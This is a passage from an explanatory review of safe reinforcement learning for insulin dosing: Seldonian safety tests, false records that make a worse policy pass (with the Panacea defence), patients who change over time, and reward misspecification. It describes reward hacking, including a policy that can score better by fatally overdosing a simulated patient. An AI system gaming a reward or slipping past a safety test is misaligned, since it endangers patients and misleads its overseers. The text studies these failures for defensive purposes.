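Considering more boxes makes the test stricter. If there were only one candidate, chosen before anyone looked at the records, two bounds would share the 0.05 and the margin for 19 days would be 0.48. With 27 candidates, a box needs about 42 days to reach the same margin. Each added candidate has a smaller effect as the number grows, however. With 1,000 boxes, the margin for 19 days would be 1.14, about 1.5 times the margin with 27.

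### What happened to adult#003

Thomas and colleagues ran the new algorithm for 200 trials, using the same range of data sizes as for the unconstrained search. It never chose a box that increased low glucose. If the true failure rate at some amount of data were 1.5% or higher, the chance of 200 trials without a failure would be less than 5%, so the algorithm did better than its 5% limit. This is unsurprising, because Boole's inequality allows for the worst case of how errors combine, and errors for overlapping boxes tend to occur together.

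The algorithm first returned solutions with about one month of records. With about five months, it returned a new box in every trial. The supplement describes this point as "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six months. In the 2017 version of the experiment, Thomas and colleagues reported that the algorithm needed three to six months.

Every box the search returned also improved the expected return, although the constraint did not require that. Time at or below 70 mg/dL fell below its original 1.02% in every trial that changed the settings. For adult#003, the boxes that most clearly reduced low glucose evidently also did well on expected return.

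Without the control variate, the algorithm occasionally chose harmful boxes, though in well under 5% of trials. So the zero failure rate depended partly on having a useful model of the patient, but the 5% limit didn't depend on the model.

The unconstrained search needed roughly 75 days before 95% of its choices avoided increasing low glucose, and the algorithm with the test began returning solutions frequently at about the same point. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee adds little delay. The comparison also means that most of the test's protection came in the first 75 days, mainly from leaving the settings unchanged. For adult#003, a rule to wait 75 days would have kept the failure rate at about 5% without any test. But no one would know the right waiting time for a new patient, and the test determines it from how much that patient's own days vary.

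### What the constraint left out

The algorithm slightly increased the time above 180 mg/dL, which it had not been set up to avoid. The size of the increase is unclear because the supplement gives the original figure as 0.0583%, or less than a minute a day. This is probably a fraction of the day mislabelled as a percentage, in which case the original time was 5.8% and the plotted results span only about three minutes a day. Either way, the increase was small for this adult, but only because of the boxes available.

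Thomas and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three other definitions of harm, using 32 trials for each. One was the time spent at or below 70 mg/dL, which is closer to the harm that patients fear than the original measure. The algorithm again kept harmful changes well below 5%, but it needed more records to find a solution. This is probably because the original measure counts every reading below 108 mg/dL, so almost every day supplies some information, while many days have no reading at or below 70.

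Another definition was a fall in the expected return itself, as in the earlier advertising algorithms. With this constraint, the algorithm again had at least the required probability of changing the settings only when the change improved the return.

When they limited time above 180 mg/dL instead, every trial ended in No Solution Found. Thomas and colleagues describe this outcome as ideal, because no box could improve the return without adding to that time. But the published pseudocode tests only for harm, not for a better return, so a box with less high glucose and a worse return could have passed and become the new setting. None did, even with up to a year of records, which suggests that the differences in high glucose were also too small to establish. No Solution Found can mean either that no good solution exists or that the records are too limited to identify one, and the output doesn't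 show which. Thomas and colleagues list how to explain the result to the user as an open problem.

The trade-off between highs and lows depends on the patient's starting settings. In another experiment, the physician's range was much worse, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10. A CR that high gives too little insulin for meals, and a CF that low overcorrects afterwards, so the adult had both highs and lows. The algorithm constrained only low glucose, but its solutions reduced both, and it caused no harmful change in 32 trials.

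### Ten adults

The runs on all ten virtual adults help check whether the results for a single adult were luck. Thomas and colleagues ran 32 trials for each adult with each of the four versions of the constraint, and the rate of harmful changes stayed well below 5% in every case.

For eight of the ten adults, no box could improve the return without breaking the limit on time above 180 mg/dL, so the algorithm usually produced no result under that constraint. (The footnote reporting this has "hypoglycaemia", apparently a mistake for "hyperglycaemia".) The problem found with adult#003 was therefore typical. Limiting both highs and lows leaves few options when the policy has only two numbers and the starting range is already reasonable.

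Thirty-two trials is a small number for checking a 5% limit. Even if none fails, the true failure rate for that adult and amount of data could plausibly be as high as 9%. The ten adults together give stronger evidence, since a badly wrong test would probably have failed somewhere. But all ten come from the same simulator, and each adult's response to insulin stays the same throughout.

### The Toolkit's version

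The Seldonian Toolkit repeats the experiment with a different virtual adult, simulator and form of test. It uses adult#008 in simglucose, with starting ranges of 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. The new box can be centred anywhere that keeps it inside these ranges, so there are infinitely many candidates and the 0.05 cannot be divided among them.

The Toolkit avoids the problem by splitting the records in half. The algorithm uses the first half to choose one promising box and the second half to test it. Because the second half wasn't used to choose the box, the test covers a single candidate and can use the full 0.05. The drawback is that each half contains fewer days. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same two-stage design to train language models, and its algorithm returns No Solution Found if the candidate fails the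 second stage.

The developers ran 100 trials at each of ten data sizes, from two or three days to 2,500, and checked each chosen box on 2,000 new simulated days. The algorithm never chose a box that violated the constraint, and its boxes scored as well as those of the unconstrained search. It began returning solutions with about 15 days of data, but needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one in every trial. Both figures are rough because the data sizes are far apart, with the nearest to 1,000 being about 540 and 1,160.

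The early solutions deserve some suspicion. Of 15 days, seven or eight are used for the test, and only two or three of those fall inside a box that covers a third of the range. A solution can pass a t-test on so few days, but the result then depends heavily on assumptions about unobserved days.

The long wait for consistent solutions is harder to explain, because the Toolkit's test is in some ways more lenient. With 75 days, about 12 test days fall in the box, and a t-test at 5% has a margin of 0.52 standard deviations. The test adds no second margin for the current range, because the developers entered that range's low-glucose score as a fixed number to beat. They got this score, about −5.4, by simulating 5,000 days, which would take a real patient almost 14 years to record. With 27 boxes and an estimated baseline, the corresponding figure was 1.12 standard deviations, yet that version returned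 a solution every time within six months.

The slower finish must therefore come from the adult, the search or the reward. The reward is a plausible cause because its fifth-power penalty lets a few days with very low blood glucose dominate the average.

Splitting the records also changes what happens when a search overfits. A box that has shrunk to a few lucky days, as in the developers' first attempt, would usually contain too few test days to pass the safety test, so the patient would be safe but would get no improvement. The developers still had to fix the size of the box to make the algorithm useful.

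### How far the guarantee reaches

The guarantee covers an average, so it can miss rare and severe lows. Suppose new settings replaced four hours a day at a healthy 95 mg/dL with four hours at 108, but caused half an hour at 45 every fourth day. Most patients would consider their lows worse, but the main experiment's measure would count this as less low glucose, because the small penalties for the hours at 95 add up to more than the large penalty for the occasional half-hour at 45.

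Constraining severe lows directly is not a reliable remedy with a t-test, which handles rare events badly. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a user could score a day as −1 if the undesirable outcome occurred and 0 otherwise. If a severe low occurs on one day in 100, there is a 47% chance that 75 days of records contain none. In that case every day scores zero, so the standard deviation and all the margins are also zero. Under the rule in the pseudocode, every box that contains a logged day then passes, and the algorithm chooses by estimated return alone. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would show how much uncertainty remains. At the same confidence level, 19 days without a severe low are compatible with one on 28% of days.

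This is an extreme case of a general weakness in the t-test, which assumes that the average of the daily values is approximately normally distributed. That assumption is doubtful for 19 days with occasional deep lows. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" because it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one, so its 5% limit is only approximate. They point out that medical research routinely uses the same tests.

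Hoeffding's inequality could give a strict guarantee, because its bound holds for any distribution whose values have known limits. If no day can score worse than one spent entirely at 40 mg/dL, the algorithm would need about 64,000 days (176 years) inside a box to estimate the box's low-glucose score to within 0.02 at the required confidence. In practice, one patient can therefore have only an approximate guarantee or none.

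The comparison is also only as demanding as the current range, which in these experiments is the physician's whole rectangle, including the dangerous settings near CR 8.5. A new box could cause less low glucose than the rectangle but more than a single good pair of settings that the patient had used before. Collecting the records takes months of varied settings, some of them poor, so a patient who was doing well might do worse for a while and end up about where they started. The guarantee applies to the average over the new box, so it would not cover a clinician who picked one corner and used that pair every day.

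Running the algorithm repeatedly weakens the safety guarantee. Thomas and colleagues note that with k runs, the chance of at least one harmful change can reach k times δ. With monthly runs at 5% each, it could reach 60% after a year. After 20 runs the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the risk. A clinic could divide the 0.05 among the planned runs, but changes would then be slower. A better solution may be confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid however often someone checks them, but these were still future work in 2019.

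The method also helps only with policies that the algorithm itself selects. *Conformal Policy Control* notes that Seldonian algorithms in general can certify the solutions they return but can't regulate a policy that someone else has trained. A safety test could at most accept or reject a pump maker's existing controller.

Users of a Seldonian algorithm can state a limit on harm directly instead of tuning penalty weights, as *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also observes. They still have to decide what counts as harm. Thomas and colleagues leave this to clinicians, who would also decide such things as whether a slight increase in mild lows is acceptable if highs fall significantly, and what "slight", "mild" and "significant" should mean in numbers. Thomas and colleagues also leave open the shape of the reward, which might, for example, have no penalty within a healthy range.

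They say that nobody should use the algorithm on patients as it stands. A clinical version would probably need a better dosing rule that accounts for insulin on board and physical activity, and perhaps also adjusts the glucose target and the basal rate. A more flexible rule, such as a neural network, would need a different Seldonian algorithm, because the 27-box version works only with a short list of candidates. Such a rule would also replace two readable intervals with a long list of numbers that a clinician couldn't check. They recommend new simulations before any trial on people, using the exact rule, reward and constraint intended for the clinic, with exercise and more realistic delays between an injection and the measured change in glucose.

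Even those simulations would not check two assumptions behind the safety test: that the records are accurate, and that the patient will respond to insulin next month as they did while the records were collected.

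## When the records are corrupted or the patient changes

The safety test's 5% limit depends on the days being independent, the records being correct, and the patient still responding to insulin as they did when the records were made. Some dependence between days weakens the limit but does not invalidate it. False records can do much more damage, and a change in the patient can make approved settings harmful even if the old records are accurate.

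### Days that affect each other

A late dinner affects the next morning's glucose, and an infection can last for days, so bad days tend to come in runs. Seventy-five such days contain less information than 75 independent ones, but the t-test calculates its margins as if the days were independent.

Suppose that 30% of each day's deviation from the average carries over to the next day. The variance of a 75-day average is then 1.3/0.7, or about 1.86, times the value used in the test, so the 75 days give only as much information as about 40 independent days. The optimistic figure for the current range would be wrong about 1.5% of the time instead of 0.18%. The boxes are affected less because the settings change at random every morning, which scatters each box's days through the records. Their error probability only doubles, to about 0.35% each. Adding the error probabilities for all 28 bounds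 limits the chance that any of them is wrong to about 11%, instead of 5%.

### How one false record can change the result

Ozisik and Thomas (2020) studied the second assumption in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* by imagining an adversary who adds k false records to make a bad policy pass the safety test. Most errors in medical records are accidents, but a test that withstands k deliberately chosen false records will also withstand k accidental ones.

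Their measure, α-security, describes how far the false records can raise the test's pessimistic estimate of a new policy. A test is secure with constant α if raising the pass mark by α keeps the chance of passing below 5% for any policy worse than the current one, whatever the k false records contain. A smaller α means a more robust test.

The weakness comes from the importance weights. In the 27-box search, every day inside a box counts equally, so one false day among 19 has limited influence. But with more general policies, a record gets a very large weight if its settings are rare under the current policy and common under the new one. A single false record can then count for more than hundreds of genuine ones.

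Ozisik and Thomas tested this on adult#003 in simglucose, with CR between 5 and 50 and CF between 1 and 31. They rescaled returns to between 0 and 1. The current policy had a true return of about 0.218 and the new one about 0.145, so the new policy should have failed. They created 1,500 genuine records, added false ones and repeated the process 750 times. With weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, one false record raised the worse policy's chance of passing from around 0% to around 100%. With ordinary importance sampling, the same jump came at 49 false records, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset.

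A rough calculation shows why the numbers differ so much. Suppose the genuine records have an average weight of 1, and a false record has a weight of 300 and a perfect return of 1. The weighted estimate is then:

(1,500 × 0.145 + 300 × 1) / (1,500 + 300) = 0.29

The bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts a margin of about 0.03 here. The result is 0.26, above the pass mark of 0.218.

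For ordinary importance sampling, the margin is proportional to the largest possible weight, so it is about 300 × 0.03, or 9. The pessimistic estimate is 0.11 with 48 false records, so the policy fails, and 0.30 with 49, so it passes, which matches the published count. But on a scale from 0 to 1, a margin of 9 is so large that hardly any policy could ever pass on genuine records. It took more false records to get the policy past the ordinary version only because that version was too cautious to be useful. Ozisik and Thomas also warn against concluding that it is the more robust of the two.

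### Capping the weights

Their more robust algorithm, Panacea, limits the damage by capping each record's weight. The user chooses an acceptable α and an upper limit on the number of false records, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these. For ordinary importance sampling with 1,500 genuine records, 49 false ones and an α of 0.1, the cap is about 3.1, so a record with a weight of 300 keeps about a hundredth of its influence.

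With an α of 0.1, ordinary importance sampling never approved the worse policy, even with 150 false records. Larger values gave little protection. At 0.5 the test failed after 59 false records, and at 5 it failed after 49, the same number as without Panacea. An α of 0.5 is too large here because the two policies differ by only 0.073. A user needs some idea of how much good and bad policies differ before choosing α.

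The cap also reduces the weights of genuine records, which makes good policies look worse than they are, so the patient keeps the current treatment more often. With weighted importance sampling, the test withstood false records until there were 65 of them, whether α was 0.01 or 0.5. But at both values, the published formula sets the cap no higher than the smallest possible weight, so every record ends up with the same weight. The estimate is then the average return in the records, whichever new policy is being tested, so the test can't identify a better policy.

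Panacea's guarantee also requires an upper limit on the number of false records, which a clinic would rarely know. In the experiments, the researchers gave it the exact number. Deleting suspicious records isn't a safe alternative, because genuine but rare events, including the severe blood-sugar lows that matter most, can look like errors.

### Miscounted meals and doses not taken

Ozisik and Thomas suggest that a wrongly set pump could produce 49 bad records in a morning. If each record covers a whole day, as in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, 49 records would take seven weeks to collect, but the single record that defeats the weighted version would take one day.

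Many ordinary errors are less dramatic, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the settings. Carbohydrate miscounts that vary at random mainly make the results noisier, so the test needs more days. A consistent miscount can be harmless while it continues. Suppose a person always counts a 60 g meal as 50 g and needs 6 units for it. The CR that best fits the records will be about 8.3, because 50/8.3 is 6. This approved setting becomes dangerous if the person later starts weighing food and enters the correct 60 g. The calculator then gives 7.2 units and, at 36 mg/dL per unit, the extra 1.2 units lower glucose from a target of 108 mg/dL to about 65.

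Missed entries matter most when they hide lows. If a sensor loses its signal during a low, that day's score is too high. This error raises scores most for settings that cause more lows, which are the settings the test should reject.

A recommended dose that the person doesn't take causes a similar problem. Someone using a CR of 8.5 might find the suggested dose alarming and inject less. If the records contain the setting but not the smaller dose, the test wrongly attributes the good day that follows to the strong setting. The person may then trust the approved setting and take the full dose. In the simulator that Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built for *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, virtual patients don't always follow the algorithm's recommendations. Clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a dose can also distort comparisons.

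Even an accurate pump log may not show how much insulin reached the body. *DiabAgent* (2026) describes a simulated adolescent with a leaking infusion set, a drifting sensor and unreported meals. The AI agent managing treatment could see only the measurements and device records, while the evaluators could see how much insulin reached the tissue. Changing the infusion set stopped the leak only temporarily. In records like these, a leak makes large doses look safer than they are.

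Panacea is poorly suited to such errors because it limits the influence of a small number of false records, whereas a habitual miscount or a slow leak makes many records slightly wrong.

### Settings that passed before the patient changed

Suppose a person's current settings are a CR of 12 and a CF of 15, and an algorithm proposes 10 and 12.5, as in the worked meal. For 60 g of carbohydrate at a glucose of 180 mg/dL, the current pair gives 9.8 units and the new pair 11.8. When the records were collected, the person needed 11.8 units to reach the target of 108 mg/dL. The new pair therefore gave the better return, and with enough days of records it could pass a test that protects the expected return.

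After the switch, the person starts exercising regularly, and each unit of insulin lowers their glucose more than before. The table shows the final glucose for the same meal, ignoring the body's own defences against low glucose.

| Rise in insulin sensitivity | Old settings (CR 12, CF 15) | New settings (CR 10, CF 12.5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 133 mg/dL | 108 mg/dL |
| 10% | 120 mg/dL | 93 mg/dL |
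| 20% | 108 mg/dL | 79 mg/dL |
| 30% | 96 mg/dL | 64 mg/dL |

After a 20% rise, the old settings are exactly right, and the new ones leave too little margin for error if the patient miscounts the carbohydrates in a meal. After a 30% rise, the new settings cause hypoglycaemia even when the count is correct.

Testing for low glucose instead of return would not solve this, because that test also uses only the old days.

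### Forecasting from a trend

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) adapts the Seldonian approach to patients who change gradually. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem.) Its algorithm, SPIN, tests whether a new policy will be better in the coming days, not whether it would have been better on average in the past.

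SPIN uses importance sampling to estimate how a policy would have performed on each past day, then fits a smooth curve to these estimates and extends it into the next few days. It measures the uncertainty in this forecast with the wild bootstrap. This method takes the gaps between the daily estimates and the curve, randomly flips the signs of some of them, adds them back to the curve and fits a new curve. Repeating this hundreds of times gives a range of plausible forecasts.

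The patient switches only if the pessimistic forecast for the new policy is better than the optimistic forecast for the current one. The current policy needs a forecast too, because it may also be getting better or worse. Like the Seldonian Toolkit, SPIN chooses the new policy using one part of the records and tests it on the other.

Suppose that over six months, the new policy's advantage in return falls steadily from 0.06 to 0.01. The average advantage is 0.035, which favours switching. But a straight line through the six monthly values reaches zero next month and is negative after that, so the forecast is a reason not to switch.

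No method can forecast a patient who may change arbitrarily. Chandak and colleagues first considered limiting how much the patient's responses can change from one day to the next, but the resulting bound on the return was far too loose. They instead assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve without sudden jumps, and that the noise is independent from one day to the next. An infection that starts overnight breaks the first assumption, and days that affect each other break the second. They also assume that past doses don't influence how the patient changes, which would be wrong if, say, fewer lows led someone to exercise more.

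In the diabetes simulation, a virtual patient's insulin sensitivity and other characteristics oscillated between two known configurations. The policy calculated doses with the bolus formula, starting with CR and CF close to the best values for the first day. SPIN's failure rate stayed near the intended 5%, although the simulated patient didn't follow the assumed curve exactly. An ordinary safety test that assumed an unchanging patient failed much more often, and its average improvement was no better.

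The researchers plot the diabetes failure rates but give exact figures only for their other test, a simulated system that recommends products to a user whose interests change. The table shows how often each method chose a policy worse than the original.

| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety test | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
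| Forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The ordinary test failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes the returns vary more, which widens the margins, so the test approves fewer new policies. When change is slow, the margins stay narrow even as the old average becomes misleading. Ignoring a gradual change in a patient is therefore not necessarily safer than ignoring a rapid one. The last row shows that forecasting alone gives little protection. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), the earlier work that SPIN builds on, used forecasts without a safety guarantee.

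SPIN protects only the expected return and sets no separate limit on low glucose. It also can't forecast a change that starts after the last record, as in the exercise example, because the past trend is flat. Using only recent days has the same problem, and the smaller amount of data also widens the test's margins.

### Later attempts to handle change

Newer methods relax some of these assumptions, but none provides a tested guarantee against low glucose in a changing patient. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, argue that extrapolating a trend in past performance can give badly biased forecasts. Their method instead uses recurring patterns, such as differences between weekdays and weekends, and gives weight to past records from the same part of the cycle. A regression model estimates the rest of the change.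 This could suit someone whose insulin needs follow a weekly routine, but the method has no earlier cycle to learn from when a patient gets a first infection or starts a new exercise habit. The researchers tested it on synthetic and recommendation data, not on diabetes data.

In *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) address irregular and sudden changes. Their algorithm separates slow trends from rapid changes and adjusts its policy to both. Their tests included simulated type 1 diabetes, and they report better adaptation than earlier methods. However, the algorithm learns by interacting with the patient, so it may give bad doses while it adapts, and it has no statistical safety test.

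Recent work with formal guarantees mostly protects against changes in the policy, not in the patient. *SafeAdapt* (2026) identifies a region of policies certified as safe for an original task and keeps later updates inside it. For insulin, this would protect the patient as they were when the certificate was issued. The published tests use simple grid worlds. *Conformal Policy Control* also assumes that the environment stays the same.

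Another approach is to check doses as they are given. Kwon and colleagues trained eight reinforcement learning algorithms with safety limits and found that policies that met the limits on their training patients often broke them on new ones. A new patient poses the same problem as a patient who has changed, because the body responds differently from those the policy learned on. The team added a "shield" that predicts glucose for each likely dose and steers the policy away from doses predicted to be dangerous. The prediction model adjusts to each patient using their recent data. For two of the strongest algorithms, the shield increased time in range by 13% to 14%.

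The shield makes doses with bad forecasts less likely, but a dangerous dose is still possible. When glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield blocks all insulin and gives carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80 mg/dL, it switches off its predictions, because small prediction errors in that range caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. This leaves the original policy in control in a range that includes mild hypoglycaemia.

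A system can also hand the decision back to a person. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) tests this on a virtual adolescent whose characteristics gradually change into those of another patient during the day. The system can defer to a clinician as the original policy becomes less suitable. Handing over is easier to arrange in a hospital than at home, where the person taking over may already be confused by low glucose.

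## Reward functions that score well while the patient does badly

Most of the failures described so far happened because the algorithm estimated the right reward badly from records that were too few, false or out of date. If the reward itself is wrong, the algorithm can treat the patient badly even when its estimates are accurate. More data reduces estimation errors but doesn't correct the reward, and a more powerful algorithm can make the problem worse by finding policies that score higher and treat the patient worse. Off-policy evaluation doesn't reveal the problem either if it scores the new policy with the same reward.

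### The Magni risk function

Researchers who train policies to set insulin every few minutes often use a risk score that Magni and colleagues proposed in 2007. For a glucose reading of g mg/dL, it is:

risk(g) = 10 × (3.5506 × (ln(g)^0.8353 − 3.7932))²

The reward is the negative of the risk, so the best possible reward is zero.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Magni risk |
|---|---|
| 40 | 84 |
| 50 | 56 |
| 70 | 25 |
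| 80 | 16 |
| 108 | 3.3 |
| 139 | 0.0 |
| 180 | 3.5 |
| 280 | 25 |
| 400 | 56 |

The Magni function penalises lows much more heavily than the quadratic return in Thomas and colleagues' experiments. Under the quadratic return, a minute at 50 mg/dL is penalised as much as a minute at 190. Under the Magni function, it is penalised as much as a minute at 400. The Magni function also scores readings within the healthy range very differently. A reading of 80 gets the same risk as one of about 244, which is well into hyperglycaemia. A policy trained on this function will therefore tend to keep glucose near 139, whether or not that suits the patient.

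Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) used this reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* to train policies online on thirty virtual patients. (Their printed formula lacks a bracket and has an extra digit in the first constant. The version above, from Emerson and colleagues, gives the intended risk of 25 at both 70 and 280.) They also tried rewarding time in range and closeness to a target, but the Magni function led to less hypoglycaemia. When the patients didn't announce their meals, median risk was 6.50 and median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.73% with the policies, compared with 8.86 and 1.98% with a PID controller.

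### Good hours that offset a severe low

As with the quadratic return, a daily average of these scores can hide a short, severe low. Suppose one policy holds glucose at 180 mg/dL all day, for an average risk of 3.5. Another holds it at 139, where the risk is zero, except for half an hour at 50, where the risk is 56. Its average is 56 × 0.5/24, or about 1.2, roughly a third of the first policy's. The second policy could leave the patient at 50 for nearly an hour and a half a day before the averages were equal. Real glucose changes gradually, but averaging can hide a low in the same way.

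The longer the averaging period, the less a few hours of low glucose raise the average risk. Over ten days, three hours at 40 mg/dL raise it by only about 1.1, although three hours that low could kill someone.

Fox and colleagues found that a policy with a low average risk in validation could still fail badly in later tests. They saved a version of each policy after every round of training and tried it on ten days of validation data. When they kept the last version, almost half of the later ten-day tests ended in what they call a catastrophic failure, with glucose below 5 mg/dL. When they kept the version with the lowest average risk, nearly a fifth still did. The failure rate fell to 0.07% when they first discarded every version that had let glucose leave the range from 30 to 1,000 mg/dL during validation, then chose the lowest average risk among the rest.

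The extra rule used the same ten days of validation data, so most of the dangerous versions had already shown extreme glucose values there. The average had failed to rule them out. (The virtual patients never eat sugar when their glucose is low, so these failures are more common than they would be in people.)

A separate limit on the lowest reading is useful alongside an average, for the same reason that Thomas and colleagues limited low glucose separately from the return. But the limit has to be on the right quantity, because a floor of 30 mg/dL would still allow half an hour at 45 mg/dL.

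The Magni function also leaves out whether glucose is rising or falling. A steady 80 mg/dL and an 80 that is falling fast get the same score, though only the second needs action. Kwon and colleagues include the rate of change in their risk measure, and part of their reward comes from a two-hour forecast of glucose. The forecast lets the reward reflect a dose's effects sooner, but it also makes the reward depend on a simplified forecasting model.

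### Ending the episode to avoid further penalties

Every Magni reward is zero or negative, so further readings can never raise the total. A simulation usually stops when glucose reaches a level that nobody could survive, which Fox and colleagues set at below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. There are no penalties after that, so a policy can improve its return by killing the virtual patient early.

A ten-day run with a reading every five minutes has 2,880 readings. Standard basal and bolus treatment had a median risk of 8.34 in Fox and colleagues' tests, which gives a return of about −24,000 over ten days. If another policy began with a huge overdose, glucose might spend ten minutes at each of 70, 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 mg/dL before the run stopped. Those twelve readings have a total risk of about 1,800, so the return would be about −1,800. The fatal overdose would therefore score better than standard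 treatment, with less than a tenth of the penalty.

In practice, algorithms discount future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, each reading counts 1% less than the one before, so ordinary treatment, with a risk of 8.34 per reading, has a total penalty of 8.34/0.01, or 834, over an endless series of readings. The overdose has a penalty of about 1,670, so it no longer scores better. But early in training, a policy may control glucose so badly that the patient would otherwise stay at 400 mg/dL. The penalty for that is about 5,600, so the overdose again scores better. With a discount factor of 0.999, the overdose scores better even than ordinary treatment, whose penalty rises to about 8,300.

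The usual remedy is a large penalty for ending the run with a fatal overdose. Fox and colleagues subtract 100,000. With their discount factor of 0.99, an immediate overdose then lowers the total reward by about 91,000. Keeping a patient at 10 mg/dL forever would lower it by only about 40,000, so an immediate fatal overdose always scores worse than continuing treatment, however bad the treatment is.

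On six of the virtual patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%. It isn't clear how many of the original failures came from the termination fault, because the penalty also discourages extreme lows in general. The penalty applies only at glucose values far beyond the point where a person would need emergency help.

When Fox and colleagues adapted an already trained policy to a new patient, they replaced the penalty by adding 100 to every reward. The reward is then positive while glucose stays between about 36 and 570 mg/dL, so each further step in that range adds to the return. Adding a constant changes which policy scores best only because runs can differ in length. The Seldonian Toolkit instead fills the rest of the day with the penalty for the reading at which the simulation stopped.

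Offline learning doesn't remove the fault. Emerson and colleagues added the same penalty of 100,000 when they trained policies from fixed records, so that the algorithm would have no incentive to end a run deliberately. But an offline algorithm can learn from the penalty only if some of its records include such endings, and real patients' records should include none. They do include ordinary interruptions, such as a change of sensor. If a programmer marks these as the end of an episode, with no further negative rewards, the doses just before them will look better than they were.

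### Cheap treatment and healthy treatment

Both of these faults come from how the algorithm adds up scores. A reward can also measure the wrong thing. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this by training a policy on a "proxy" reward and judging it by a different, "true" reward. In one of their four test environments, the policy chose an insulin dose every five minutes for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, using the past four hours of glucose and insulin data.

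Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward, a medical measure of glucose risk. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit after a severe low and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the avoided emergency visits would have. Fox and colleagues had anticipated this problem, noting that their own reward did not include the price of insulin.

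At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,200 units of insulin, or about three months' supply at 47 units a day. So the result depends on how often lows lead to emergency visits and on what the patient pays for insulin. With cheaper insulin, the larger networks could also have had lower total costs.

The cost is also probably no better a goal than the risk. Giving less insulin reduces both the insulin bill and the number of low-glucose episodes, while high glucose adds no cost until its complications appear years later, so the cheapest policy would give very little insulin. The larger networks treated the patient better by the medical measure, even though they count as a failure in the experiment.

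Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reversed the roles by using a proxy that favours cheap treatment and taking the patient's health as the true reward. A later paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), uses the same arrangement, describing the proxy as the expected cost to the patient and the true reward as health risk alone.

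The reversed version is closer to the risk that should worry a clinic. The reference policy, which was not trained on the cost proxy, had a health score of −72.6 thousand. A policy trained only on cost scored −599.0 thousand, more than eight times worse. One trained directly on health scored −43.4 thousand, so it was possible to improve on the reference policy.

Cost seemed a reasonable proxy for health because the two were correlated under the reference policy. This is probably because a sensible controller gives more insulin when glucose is high, so cost tends to be low when the patient is healthy. A policy that stops giving insulin breaks this correlation, because cost is then low while the patient goes untreated. Laidlaw and colleagues define "reward hacking" as optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, but getting a lower true reward than the reference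 policy did.

A designer can try to prevent this by describing the goal more carefully. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) gives two written descriptions of a glucose reward. In the first, glucose control takes priority, and using less insulin matters only when two strategies give similar glucose levels. The second minimises cost, with a catastrophic penalty if the patient dies, and values avoiding one low reading at about 0.4 units of insulin, or 13 cents at $0.32 a unit. Only the first has a penalty that grows as glucose moves further from the ideal level, so under the second a patient could spend years at 250 mg/dL as long as they survived.

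### Staying close to a reference policy

If a proxy is reliable only in situations that the reference policy produces, one solution is to raise the proxy score without straying far from those situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested two ways of measuring how far a learned policy strays from the reference policy. The first compares the doses that the two policies would give in the same state. The second compares their "occupancy measures", or how often each policy brings the patient into each state and gives each dose there.

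| How the policy was chosen | Health score (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Trained on cost, close to the reference in doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on cost, close to the reference in states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on health | −43.4 |

(Medians of five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method.)

Keeping the learned policy's doses close to the reference policy's prevented the disaster but gave no improvement over the reference policy. Keeping both states and doses close achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on health, even though the algorithm was trained only on cost.

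A policy can keep each dose close to the reference policy's and still harm the patient, because small differences add up. Suppose a person needs 24 units of basal insulin a day, or about 0.083 units every five minutes. A policy that gives 10% less withholds only 0.008 units each time, but 2.4 units over a day. With a correction factor of 36 mg/dL per unit, the missing insulin would have lowered glucose by about 86 mg/dL, and the shortfall continues the next day. Laidlaw and colleagues plot a policy of this kind. It usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but typical glucose is far outside the healthy range. They also prove that no penalty of this general type, based only on differences in doses, can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

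For the second kind of distance, they do have a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The χ² (chi-squared) term measures how far the new policy's states and doses differ from the reference policy's. As an invented example, let r be 0.8 and the gain in the proxy be one standard deviation. Suppose the reference policy leaves glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1% of the time and the new one for 11%, with everything else in the same proportions. Then χ² is about 1, and the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If the new policy leaves glucose above 300 mg/dL for 20% of the time, χ² is about 3.6 and the bound falls to −0.2, so the true reward could be lower than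 before.

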